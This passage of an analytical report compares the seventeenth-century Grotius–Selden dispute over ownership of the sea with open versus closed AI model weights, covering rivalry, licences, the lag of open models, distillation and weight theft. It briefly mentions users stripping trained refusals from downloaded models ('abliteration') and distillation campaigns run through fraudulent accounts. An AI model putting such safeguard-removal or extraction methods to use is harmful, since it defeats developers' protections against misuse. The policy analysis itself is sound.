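The castles on the Hellespont show that the sultan could sink ships, not that he had a right to, and a critic could say the same about much of the survey. Selden could reply that he uses practice to find out what nature permits, not to turn force into right, and that his best cases are those in which outsiders went along with the claim. Emperor Frederick III wrote to the doge of Venice in 1478 and again in 1479, asking permission to ship grain through the Adriatic. The kings of Hungary asked for the same thing as a great favour. Such requests are better evidence of a right than armed force is, though even an emperor may ask permission because it is easier than fighting.

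A harder problem is that nations can break an obligatory rule for centuries, so long practice cannot by itself show that a rule is only permissive. Selden himself notes that Christian nations had stopped enslaving prisoners of war while Muslim nations had not, and he treats this as an ordinary change of custom. Most people would now say that enslaving prisoners had always been wrong, so famous nations had erred against nature for a very long time. Selden therefore needs the argument from Genesis, or a secular replacement for it, to show that nature leaves the sea to human choice. He gets some help from Grotius, who, as Selden points out, had written by 1625 that custom rather than natural reason had kept the sea from becoming property.

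Evidence that a ruler claimed a sea is also easier to find than evidence that he controlled it. Selden recognized this, at least for foreign claims. German documents repeatedly called Charles V king of the ocean, but Selden traced the title to a mistranslation of Spanish words that meant king of the islands and mainland in the ocean. He also dismissed two French edicts that ordered foreign ships to lower their topsails, because neither had passed into French law or custom.

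Selden was more generous to Britain. Caesar wrote that hardly anyone except merchants crossed from Gaul to Britain, and Selden inferred that the Britons controlled the sea and had a strong navy. Caesar met no such navy when he landed. Selden supposed that it had gone to help the Veneti, a seafaring people of Gaul, and had been sunk with their fleet shortly before.

The last chapter of Book II weakens the Danish evidence in Book I. Denmark held that English fishermen off Iceland needed a licence, renewed every seven years. Elizabeth I's government replied that asking for the licence merely acknowledged the Danish king's rights, and that he could not refuse it. England therefore accepted a Danish licence as proof of ownership in Book I but denied most of its force in Book II. Somos reports that James I's court approved an early draft but asked Selden to remove the final chapter, on British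 claims in the North Sea, which was likely to offend the king of Denmark, James's brother-in-law.

Much of this leaves the argument of Book I intact, because there Selden asks only whether anyone can own a sea. Even a false claim shows that the claimant thought ownership possible. He says that when Elizabeth quarrelled with King Sebastian of Portugal over the route to the Indies, she denied that Sebastian had lawfully acquired that sea, and whether a king could acquire one never came up. But if Selden uses disputed claims as evidence, he should also accept that the disputes weaken his case. He mentions that the Dutch and some towns of the Hanseatic League, a group of northern trading cities, had formed a union to protect free navigation in the Baltic, but he dismisses it as an attempt to infringe their neighbours' rights. In Somos's account, Selden's idea of sovereignty over the sea requires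 control that is both effective and legitimate. By that standard, the survey shows at most that such control is possible, and each claim must be proved separately.

Most of Selden's convincing cases also come from narrow waters, such as the Adriatic, the Hellespont and the Baltic. Grotius had excluded such waters, saying that he was writing about the ocean. Selden replies that the Adriatic and the Atlantic are parts of one body of water, and that their difference in size has no bearing on ownership. He admits that possessing the whole ocean would be very difficult, but says that anyone who could hold it as states hold a strait could own it.

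The reply is sound within limits, since a rule that depends on what navies can do should change when their abilities change. But it still leaves Grotius with most of what he needed in 1609. To defend the Dutch voyages, he only had to show that Portugal did not own the ocean, and few states could have owned something so difficult to possess. The British claim is weaker too, because although Selden argues at length that people can draw lines at sea, he draws none at the outer edge of the northern and western seas.

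### The argument for keeping models closed

Selden's reasoning can also be used to defend restricted access to AI models. Replacing the sea with model weights is again a modern change, and the second step below assumes what Selden tried to prove from Genesis.

1. Nature commands some things, forbids others and leaves the rest for people to settle.
2. Nature neither commands nor forbids the sharing of AI models.
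3. So people may decide by agreement or custom whether models are common or private.
4. By custom, a developer may keep a model's weights, charge for access and turn people away.
5. Nothing about weights prevents this. They are easy to copy, but a developer can guard them, and it can use servers, accounts and contracts to mark who has access.
6. A developer that would lose little by sharing a model may still refuse to share it.
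7. So a developer that really controls a model may keep it closed.

The second step is a moral premise, and anyone who thinks it is wrong to withhold a useful model will reject it. The other steps depend on several factual claims.

Selden's argument requires a custom of the kind described in step 4. Companies sell access to private models, and their customers accept the arrangement by paying, as the Muscovy Company did. Other companies publish their weights. This mixture would not have troubled Selden, who noted that Spanish law left the use of the sea almost entirely free while Spanish jurists held that the king could own it. Such a mixture is to be expected if nature permits both ownership and free use. But the argument then protects companies that publish their models as much as those that keep them private, so anyone who wants to stop open-weight releases needs a different argument. The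 custom is also very young. Companies have sold access to large language models for less than a decade, whereas Venice, by Selden's account, had been charging ships in the Adriatic since 1263.

The developer must also have real control. If thieves can take the weights, or banned users can easily return, its position starts to look like that of the French kings, whose edicts about topsails had no effect.

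A claim to a model's weights is much easier to mark out than a claim to what the model can do, because the weights are a definite file. Someone can retrain a copy of that file until it behaves quite differently. They can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which engineers call distillation, and so acquire some of its abilities without copying the file.

Lastly, the people a developer shuts out must have some reason to respect the boundary. Customers have agreed to the developer's terms, and Selden would hold them to that promise under obligatory law. People who never agreed are more like the Dutch, who had not consented to the pope's line, unless a wider custom or a law binds them too. Governments could make such a law, but they could equally agree to require developers to publish their models, since natural law doesn't settle the matter.

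## Whether one person's use leaves less for others

Grotius thought the sea should stay common partly because there was enough of it for everyone. Economists call a thing rival if one person's use leaves less for others, like a loaf of bread, and non-rival if it doesn't, like a tune. Many things fall somewhere between, such as a road, which is almost non-rival at midnight but quite rival at rush hour.

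There can be enough of a thing for everyone either because the supply is so large that nobody notices what others take, or because using it takes nothing away. Seawater is plentiful in the first sense, since each bucket drawn leaves slightly less in the sea, and whether there is enough depends on how many people come with buckets. But any number of people can light a fire from the same flame without diminishing it. A model's weights are more like the flame. Grotius and Selden argued about flames too, and this part of their dispute comes closest to AI.

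### The candle

In the fifth chapter of *The Free Sea*, Grotius ranks the wrongs that someone who tried to own the ocean could commit. Claiming sole authority over so great a sea would be overreaching, and forbidding others to fish in it would be mad greed. Stopping them from sailing would be worse still, because he loses nothing when they sail. Grotius compares this to a man who won't let another take fire from his fire, and writes, "I would accuse and sue him to condemnation" under the law of human society. He quotes a line by the poet Ennius, which he found in Cicero, saying that a man's lamp shines no less after he has lit his friend's.

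Grotius says that the fire belongs wholly to the man who refuses to share it. The example therefore shows that an owner may have to share what he owns, not that nobody owns fire. Grotius reasons that refusal must be worse when the refuser never owned the thing. The candle is therefore more useful than the sea to someone defending open weights. They can admit that a company owns its model and argue only that it should let others copy the file, since the company's own copy will work just as well afterwards.

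Selden replies in three chapters of Book I. In one he supposes, for the sake of argument, that the sea is inexhaustible, and asks whether a man is any less master of his candle because another man lights one from it. In another he complains that people who bring up the candle have moved from law to charity. In the third he turns to the poets. Grotius had quoted Ovid's story of the thirsty goddess Latona, who tells some peasants that water is common to all. Selden points out that she then begs for the water as a favour, and says everybody accepts that the lake could have an owner. In Plautus's *The Rope*, a girl sent to fetch water also appeals to kindness when she scolds a slave for grudging her what one stranger gives another. Selden adds that the Dutch did not always give water away, since brewers in Delfland paid a levy for using it.

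Selden is right that the example leaves ownership intact, but Grotius never said otherwise. They disagree instead about whether a person who is refused has a complaint that a court should hear. Grotius's sources give Selden some support, because besides Cicero, Grotius relies on Seneca's *On Benefits*, a book about doing favours.

Grotius gives a better reason than his sources do, though, when he explains why a landowner must let harmless travellers cross. He says that when people divided up the land, they seem to have divided only the uses they could not conveniently enjoy without property, and left uses that took nothing from the owner as they were. If that is correct, you never had a right to stop a man from lighting his candle from yours. Selden also traced ownership to an ancient agreement, but he could answer that it gave owners every use. Neither man could prove the agreement's terms,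 because nobody wrote them down.

Anyone asking whether one person's use leaves less for others also needs to decide what counts as a loss. According to Selden, other people's fishing, sailing and trade can make a sea worse for its owner because "less profit ariseth" from it. A merchant sailing through uses up no water but may take the owner's customers. Suppose a man charges a penny for a light from his flame. If he gives one free to somebody who would have paid, his flame is as bright as before, but he is a penny poorer. That person can then also give lights to the rest of the street.

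A developer that publishes its weights is much like the man selling lights. Its own file is unchanged, but some customers will run the model themselves or pay a cheaper firm to run it. Economists judge rivalry by the thing itself, not the income from it, so the weights are non-rival even if publishing them ruins the company. Grotius gave no weight to Portugal's lost income because he thought the trade had never been Portugal's to keep. He could not say the same about the fire, because he had called it the man's own. Whether lost income excuses a developer's refusal to publish therefore depends on what the developer is entitled to, and the fact that rivals can copy the file without damaging it doesn't settle that.

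### The law against teaching shipbuilding

Selden also cites a Roman law about teaching a skill. Asclepiades, the bishop of Chersonesus, asked the emperors to spare some people who had taught barbarians to build ships. The emperors let them go out of charity, although the penalty for such teaching was death. Selden remarks that the teachers lost none of their own skill by passing it on, and that the law still punished such teaching.

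Selden mistakenly places the law under the emperors Arcadius and Honorius. The online register *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion, AD 395-431* dates it to 24 September 419, under Honorius and Theodosius II. Arcadius had died in 408. The register otherwise supports Selden's account, and it adds that the pardon covered only past offenders and that anyone who taught the barbarians afterward would still face execution. Carbone (2021) explains in *The Defense of the Mare Nostrum in a Theodosian Constitution* that the Code of Justinian repeated the penalty about a century later but left out some of the particulars. She attributes the omission partly to that code's more abstract style and partly to requests from the church about the punishment.

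The law proves Selden's narrow point, that a state may forbid people to share something even when they lose nothing by sharing it. It is weaker evidence that an owner may refuse to share, because the shipwrights were willing to teach and the emperors forbade it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a government banning a company from publishing its weights, rather than a company choosing to keep them private.

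The case also shows a loss that the candle example leaves out. The shipwrights could build as well as ever, but the empire's fleet was worth less to it once its enemies had ships. Some knowledge is valuable mainly because other people lack it, so the advantage it gives shrinks as it spreads, even though any number of people can use it at once. A government that wants its own cyber forces to have the best model loses some of its advantage when that model is published, even though its own copy works as well as before. This loss is separate from any damage other people do with the model.

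### Fish, pearls and scattered shoals

Fishing was a harder case for Grotius than sailing. In *The Free Sea*, he writes that if a ruler could forbid any use of the sea, it would be fishing, because the fish can, in a manner of speaking, run out. He says nobody could forbid sailing, because it takes nothing from the sea.

His Scottish critic Welwod gladly took this as a concession. He reported that fishing on the east coast of Scotland had been failing for twenty years or more. White fish had once swarmed up to the shore, he said, but then Dutch fishing boats, called busses, began coming in close every day and scattered the shoals until the local fishermen could find nothing worth catching. Welwod quoted a Roman maxim that nobody should grow rich by harming someone else.

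In the *Defense*, Grotius denies having conceded anything. He says he was arguing that if even fishing must be free, sailing must be all the more so. He adds that fishing would stay free in any case, because nobody can occupy the sea and anyone may gather what an unowned place produces, as people may pick herbs in a newly discovered country.

Grotius also disputed the complaint itself, arguing that the British could fish beside the Dutch and even outdo them, because they lived closer to the fish. If the British found the work too tiring and expensive, they had no reason to begrudge the Dutch the fish they themselves left behind. A Dutch crew did nobody an injury just by occupying a spot where a British crew might have fished, any more than a ship injures others by sailing through a spot they cannot sail through at the same time. Grotius did not believe that the shoals had been scattered,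 but he said that if they had, ships had scattered them by sailing, so Welwod ought to ban sailing near the shore as well.

This last reply weakens his own position. If passing ships can drive fish away, sailing sometimes leaves less for others. His remark about two ships in one spot also weakens it, because he admits there that even sailing becomes rival where the water is crowded. His advice to the British to work harder helps only if there are enough fish for both fleets, which Welwod denied.

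Welwod's evidence was weak, however. He described a decline and blamed the foreigners, but he did not compare his coast with one that the busses had not fished. He may have been wrong about Scotland in 1613, but he was right that fishing boats can ruin a fishery, as fleets have since done in many parts of the world.

Selden distinguishes less sharply between fishing and sailing, because he thinks both can reduce an owner's profit. But he finds the loss easiest to see where people take things out of the water. He says that seas that produce pearls and coral have less of them every hour, just as a mine has less metal and a garden less fruit after people work there. Muslim rulers valued their seas partly for such things, and the Ottoman sultan had granted the French special permission to search for coral off Algiers and Tunis.

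Selden also used British pearls as an example. The Roman historian Suetonius wrote that Caesar had gone to Britain hoping for pearls, and Caesar later dedicated to Venus a breastplate that he wanted people to believe was made of British ones. Selden admitted that the pearls were small and badly coloured, but he argued that if everyone were free to collect them, there would soon be fewer pearls, or fewer of the shellfish that make them. He thought the same was true of every kind of fishing.

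Grotius and Selden both saw that a fisherman takes something from the sea and a sailor takes little or nothing, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Selden thought the loss from fishing answered anyone who said that the sea had plenty for all, while Grotius thought it removed only one of the reasons for keeping fishing free.

Another passage in the *Defense* helps Selden more than Grotius may have intended. In it, Grotius gives examples of how scarcity led people to divide land. People in dry country stopped holding land in common after they began to compete for wells, and Abraham and Lot divided their pastures when their herds grew. By that reasoning, if fish became as scarce as desert wells, people would have a good reason to divide the fishery. Grotius could then object only that nobody can occupy the water.

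### Which part of AI is the sea

Some parts of AI can be copied freely, while others are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* sorts them into five layers: data, compute, models, knowledge and energy. It calls compute, the chips and machine time needed to train or run a model, the most clearly rival of the five, although it also describes energy as "unambiguously rival". It describes a model's weights as non-rival once a developer has released them. The table below follows the paper on weights, data and compute, but the comparisons with the sea are this report's own.

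| Part of AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Closest case in the old dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No. Every copy works as well as the original. | Sailing, or lighting a candle |
| Published methods | No, but whoever had the method first loses a lead. | Teaching shipbuilding |
| Training data | Copying takes nothing away, but cleaning and storing the data takes labour, and heavy copying may lead owners to withdraw it. | Shoals that scatter |
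| Compute | Yes. A chip working for one user is not working for another. | Wells in dry country |
| Hosted service | Hardly at all when machines are idle, and yes when they are busy. | Fishing |

Training data is the hardest case to classify. Developers do not use up the text they copy, but their copying has made some of it harder for the next developer to get. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* reports that the supply of good, openly licensed data is shrinking because rights-holders have responded to AI training by restricting reuse. Welwod similarly complained that Dutch boats had driven the fish away, not that the Dutch had caught all the missing fish. What developers owe the people who wrote the text is a separate question.

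The tests that developers use to compare models are also easy to copy and to spoil. If the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before. So using information can sometimes ruin it for others, even though copying the file doesn't damage it.

The paper tries to show that all five layers are commons in the tradition of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared pastures and fisheries. It therefore tries to show that each layer is in some way "subtractable", Ostrom's word for rival. It has a good argument for data and tests, taken from Ostrom's later work on knowledge. The information doesn't wear out, but the people who check, document and maintain it have limited time.

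The argument is less convincing for weights. The paper says that their governance is subtractable because a developer chooses whether to publish them, offer them to selected users or keep them behind a paid service. That choice determines who may use the weights, but it doesn't make one person's use leave less for others.

### A terabyte and a chip-hour

A rough calculation shows how different weights and compute are. A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and each is stored in 8 bits (one byte), the file takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

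Copying those eight trillion bits over a connection that carries a billion bits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or just under two and a quarter hours, and leaves two identical files. If a thousand people download the model, the thousandth gets as good a copy as the first, and each person stores it on their own disk. The transfer uses some network capacity, but the developer need not provide it, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

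Running the model does leave less for others. The computer has to hold the model's weights in its chips' memory and calculate with them to produce each piece of an answer. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, it takes ten chips just to hold the weights, and more in practice because the calculation also needs memory. One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour. A provider with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours to sell each day. If one customer's work takes 6,000 of them, 18,000 are left for everybody else. Nobody can copy a chip-hour, and the provider can't sell it again once a customer has used it.

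Providers handle many requests together on the same chips, so one more user slows the others very little when demand is low. When the chips are at capacity, the provider must make people wait, turn some away or charge more.

Downloading a model is therefore like sailing, and in one way Grotius's argument fits models better than the sea, because two people can run their own copies of a model at the same time without getting in each other's way, while two ships can't occupy the same stretch of water. Using a hosted model is more like fishing, because each user takes from a limited supply.

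Chip-hours are only partly like fish. Fish left in the sea can breed, and a fleet that takes too many this year will find fewer next year. An unused chip-hour is lost, and heavy use today makes customers queue but leaves about as many chip-hours for tomorrow. A harbour with a fixed number of berths may therefore be a closer comparison.

Someone who downloads a model still has to run it somewhere. A hospital that keeps its patients' records in the building needs its own chips, and if chips are scarce, it competes for them with everyone else who wants them. Publishing the weights changes whose machines run the model but doesn't reduce the computation required. To a person without access to suitable hardware, a free copy of a trillion-parameter model is a bit like the freedom of the seas to a person without a ship. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* makes a related point, arguing that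 open weights do little to spread power if a few firms control the compute that runs them.

Grotius's distinction between sailing and fishing also makes restricted access look odd. On his view, an owner has even less excuse for refusing a use that takes nothing than for refusing one that takes something. Yet a developer that sells access to a private model lets customers use up its scarce chip-hours but refuses them the model file, which it could copy almost for free.

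The developer may have good reasons to keep the weights private. Selling queries pays for the training, and keeping the weights private lets the developer watch for misuse. A shortage of machines is a fair reason to ration queries, but it can't justify withholding the weights. If the developer published them, some customers would run the model elsewhere, and the developer's own machines would be less busy.

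### Roman categories for AI

Roman law had more precise terms than "common" and "private". The legal scholar Carol Rose, in *Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators* (2003), applied the Roman categories of non-private property to information. Roman lawyers distinguished things that nobody owned yet, such as wild animals, from things common to everyone, such as the sea. They had separate categories for public things, such as harbours, for the property of corporate bodies, and for sacred things. Grotius used some of these distinctions when he set the sea apart from a fisherman's catch and from a public river.

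In AI, these categories separate cases that are all called "open". Published weights are like the sea in that one person's use leaves no less for others. A developer that collects web pages for training leaves them on the web, whereas a fisherman removes his catch from the sea, though both may seem to take what is free to anyone. A supercomputer that a government pays for and opens to researchers is more like a harbour, which belongs to the public but has limited room, so somebody must decide who goes in first. The United States runs a programme of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, and the European Union runs EuroHPC.

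Rose has also long argued that roads and waterways become more valuable as more people trade along them. A published model may likewise become more valuable as users share the tools and improved versions they have made. Grotius needed only the weaker claim that one person's use does no harm to the next. If Rose's point carries over to weights, each new user may leave the others slightly better off, at least until there are too many users for the available chips.

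A resource that only one project can use at a time can also produce something that anyone can copy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on publicly funded supercomputer time. No other project could use the chip-hours that went into training, but anyone can now copy the model without repeating that training.

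## Whether a model can be kept closed

Grotius also argued that the sea should remain common because nobody could take possession of it. Economists make a similar point when they ask whether a good is excludable, meaning that someone can feasibly keep others from using it. A house is excludable because it has a door, but a lighthouse beam isn't, since any passing ship can see it. AI models are harder to classify. Whether a model is excludable changes once its developer publishes the weights, and keeping the weights private doesn't always prevent others from obtaining the model's capabilities.

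### Before and after release

In autumn 2026 one model went from closed to open in less than two weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Maier (2026) remarked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until then "open-weight" described an intention, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its claims.

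For those twelve days Moonshot kept the weights on machines it controlled, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and charged customers $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens. A company that does this can also refuse a question, slow a customer down or close an account, at little extra cost because it needs the machines and billing system anyway. Grotius accepted that people own wine by owning the vessel, and Selden thought the clearest sign of possessing a sea was letting others in or keeping them out at will. A developer with unpublished weights meets both tests, because it controls the machines that hold the model and decides who can use it.

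A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over them, because others keep their copies even if the developer later takes its own page down. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards as people find ways round them, but that such options "are lost permanently" after release.

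The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Z.ai could not turn the testers away, and they did not have to tell Z.ai that they were running the model.

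Users also change the models they download. Just Security reports that people have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Retraining changes a model's weights, so even a developer that could search every disk for exact copies would miss many of these. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals, a method CAISI calls "abliteration".

A developer of open models therefore has to take precautions before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Maier adds that the company measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. If somebody later discovers another dangerous ability, Moonshot can leave it out of the next model but can't remove it from the copies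 people already have.

A developer that releases a model can still keep the method of making it, and the next model, to itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### What a licence can still do

Many developers attach conditions to the model weights they publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, classes some open weights as unrestricted, others as restricted in use and a few as non-commercial. It classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as restricted and Kimi K2.6, released the following April, as unrestricted.

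A licence works best on people the developer can find and who have something to lose. A large company that wants to put the model in a product will probably have lawyers read the terms, because the developer can see the product and sue. A website that hosts the file may remove a copy when the developer complains. So a licence can influence which businesses use a model openly, and may make some of them pay.

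The terms can't do much about anyone else. The file runs the same way whether or not the user has agreed to them, and the developer can't see what people do with it on their own machines. Someone who gets a copy from a friend may never have seen the terms, like a stranger who rows up to fish off Ulpian's two estates. If the developer wins a claim for breach, a court can order one user to pay or to delete a copy, but all the other copies remain. The developer can write stricter terms for its next model, but they won't apply to the one it has already released.

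### A decision nobody can take back

Moonshot could keep people away from the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 November but not on 5 November, because in between it had decided to release them. Nothing in the dispute over the sea works quite like this. Grotius held that the sea was common before anybody sailed on it and that nothing Portugal did could change that. Selden thought people could change it by agreement or custom, but he too began with a sea that existed before them, and the changes he described ran from common to private. A model moves in the opposite direction, starting out in the hands of whoever trained it and becoming available to everyone when that developer chooses.

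Changes in who could use or control the sea were also reversible. In Grotius's example, a man who builds a house on the shore loses his claim when it falls down, and the ground is free for anyone else to use. One of Selden's kings could neglect a sea for a generation and then send out a fleet to regain control, and a new treaty could close a strait that an old one had opened. Neither writer had to consider what a state should do if opening its sea would be permanent.

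Roman law offers a closer parallel on land. When consuls threw coins to a crowd, each coin belonged to whoever caught it, although the consuls had no particular recipient in mind. Justinian's *Institutes* treats this as a valid way to give property away. But each coin went to only one person, and a consul who changed his mind could stop throwing.

A developer that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, after learning more about what the model can do, but it can't take back weights it has published. That is a reason to wait when the developer is unsure, though not always a strong one. People who would have used the model go without it in the meantime, and how much the delay achieves depends largely on how long the developer's lead lasts, since another company may soon publish a model as good.

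### How far behind the open models are

Several groups measured that lead in 2026 as the time since closed models first reached the level of the current best open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

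Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged over a longer period. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They tested this by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results and recalculating the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples.

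On this test the lag averaged four months. It grew to six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had found a gap of about 7 points and three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rise in the best score converts it into a gap in time. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Mozilla put the gap on 1 September at 5 points, which is 0.36 of a year, or a little over four months. The same calculation turns Epoch's earlier average gap of 8 points into nearly seven months, although Epoch's headline figure was four months. One reason for the difference is that the headline test counts near-ties as ties. The stricter test gives six months, which is much closer.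 The calculation is also approximate because the best score rises in jumps, when new models come out, rather than steadily. Two reports of a "four-month gap" may therefore describe gaps of different sizes.

Government testers have often found longer lags than developers claim. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind, while the developer's own results suggested about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

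| Source | What it measured | When in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Many tests combined, average over the period | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | July | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | Summer | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
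| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many tests combined | 3 December | 93 days |

### What the averages hide

An average score mixes tests that still separate the models with tests that no longer do. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent on a set of advanced high-school maths problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95. On a test of writing exploits for software inside the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview 57. The gap on an index that includes both tests will fall somewhere in between, so the index is of little use to someone who cares about only one of them.

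Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows the same unevenness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch also tested six models on its own office tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports, and Mantell and Stewart write that the open ones struggled even when the task was well defined. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more impressed in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), and think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

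Extrapolating trends is no more reliable. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a line through open models' lags behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it reached zero on that date. When Dborin did the same with 18 separate measures, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above all but one closed model on the main index, according to Willison. But on 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of three months using the firm's other index.

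The published figures may also understate the lead. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It adds that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and outsiders can't compare open models with ones kept secret. AISI thinks its tests slightly overstate the lead, because it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models.

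An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the best one. According to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index in June, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months old. Claude Fable 5, by then the best closed model, scored 60.

On these figures, a closed developer can keep others from reaching a given level of ability for only a few months. To stay ahead, it must train a better model before they catch up. Its position is closer to that of Grotius's ship, which holds the water under its hull only until it moves on, than to ownership of a stretch of sea. The lag also depends on other companies' choices. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon stopped publishing, people who rely on open models would fall further behind even if the closed models stayed the same. A developer that wants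 to keep an ability scarce can't stop these rivals from publishing, just as the pope's line could not bind the Dutch.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

A rival can also catch up by distillation, which needs only the closed model's answers. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, which laboratories apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model without permission.

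Distillation is hard to prevent because a closed developer sells its model's answers, and a competitor can train on them even if the weights stay secure. The developer can limit each account's queries, ban accounts that seem to be collecting data and hide the model's reasoning steps, but it still has to show customers some output.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations of distillation have grown larger and more specific. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it published no figures. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs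 Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News. Some of the laboratories had also bought users' transcripts from resellers, which Anthropic can't stop by closing the laboratories' accounts. At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

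These companies compete with the firms they accuse, and the number of exchanges measures how much effort those firms made, not how much they benefited. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese reply from Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to kick away the ladder.

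Neither side disputes that the technique is useful. If the accusations are right, Anthropic lost part of what made its weights worth guarding, even though it kept control of them throughout.

### Theft and independent discovery

Somebody may also take the weights themselves. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't make the model private again.

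The size of the file that holds a model's weights gives a developer some protection. If the developer lets only one megabyte per second leave the machines that store it, copying a terabyte takes more than eleven days instead of about two hours, and somebody may notice. A transfer limit doesn't help against an employee who walks out with a disk. A developer that serves customers on several continents may also have to guard copies of the weights in many data centres.

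In one respect, leaked weights are more like Grotius's deer than his coat. A thief who takes a coat has the only one, and the police can bring it back. A developer whose weights leak still has them, but it can no longer keep others out, and no court can restore that power once the file has spread. That doesn't mean the developer should lose its right to the weights, as the hunter loses his right to the deer, since the deer ran off by itself and a thief had to carry the weights away. Not every theft ends the power to exclude. A government that stole a model for its own use would probably keep it secret, and then two parties could exclude everyone else instead of one.

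Some rivals can work out how to build an equally good model without the file or the answers. This gets cheaper every year. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every 8.4 months, though the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 13 months. In another estimate, the cost falls by a factor of 1,000 in five years, or about four each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million a year later and $100,000 after five years. Kembery warns that progress may run into unknown limits, and both estimates are a few years old.

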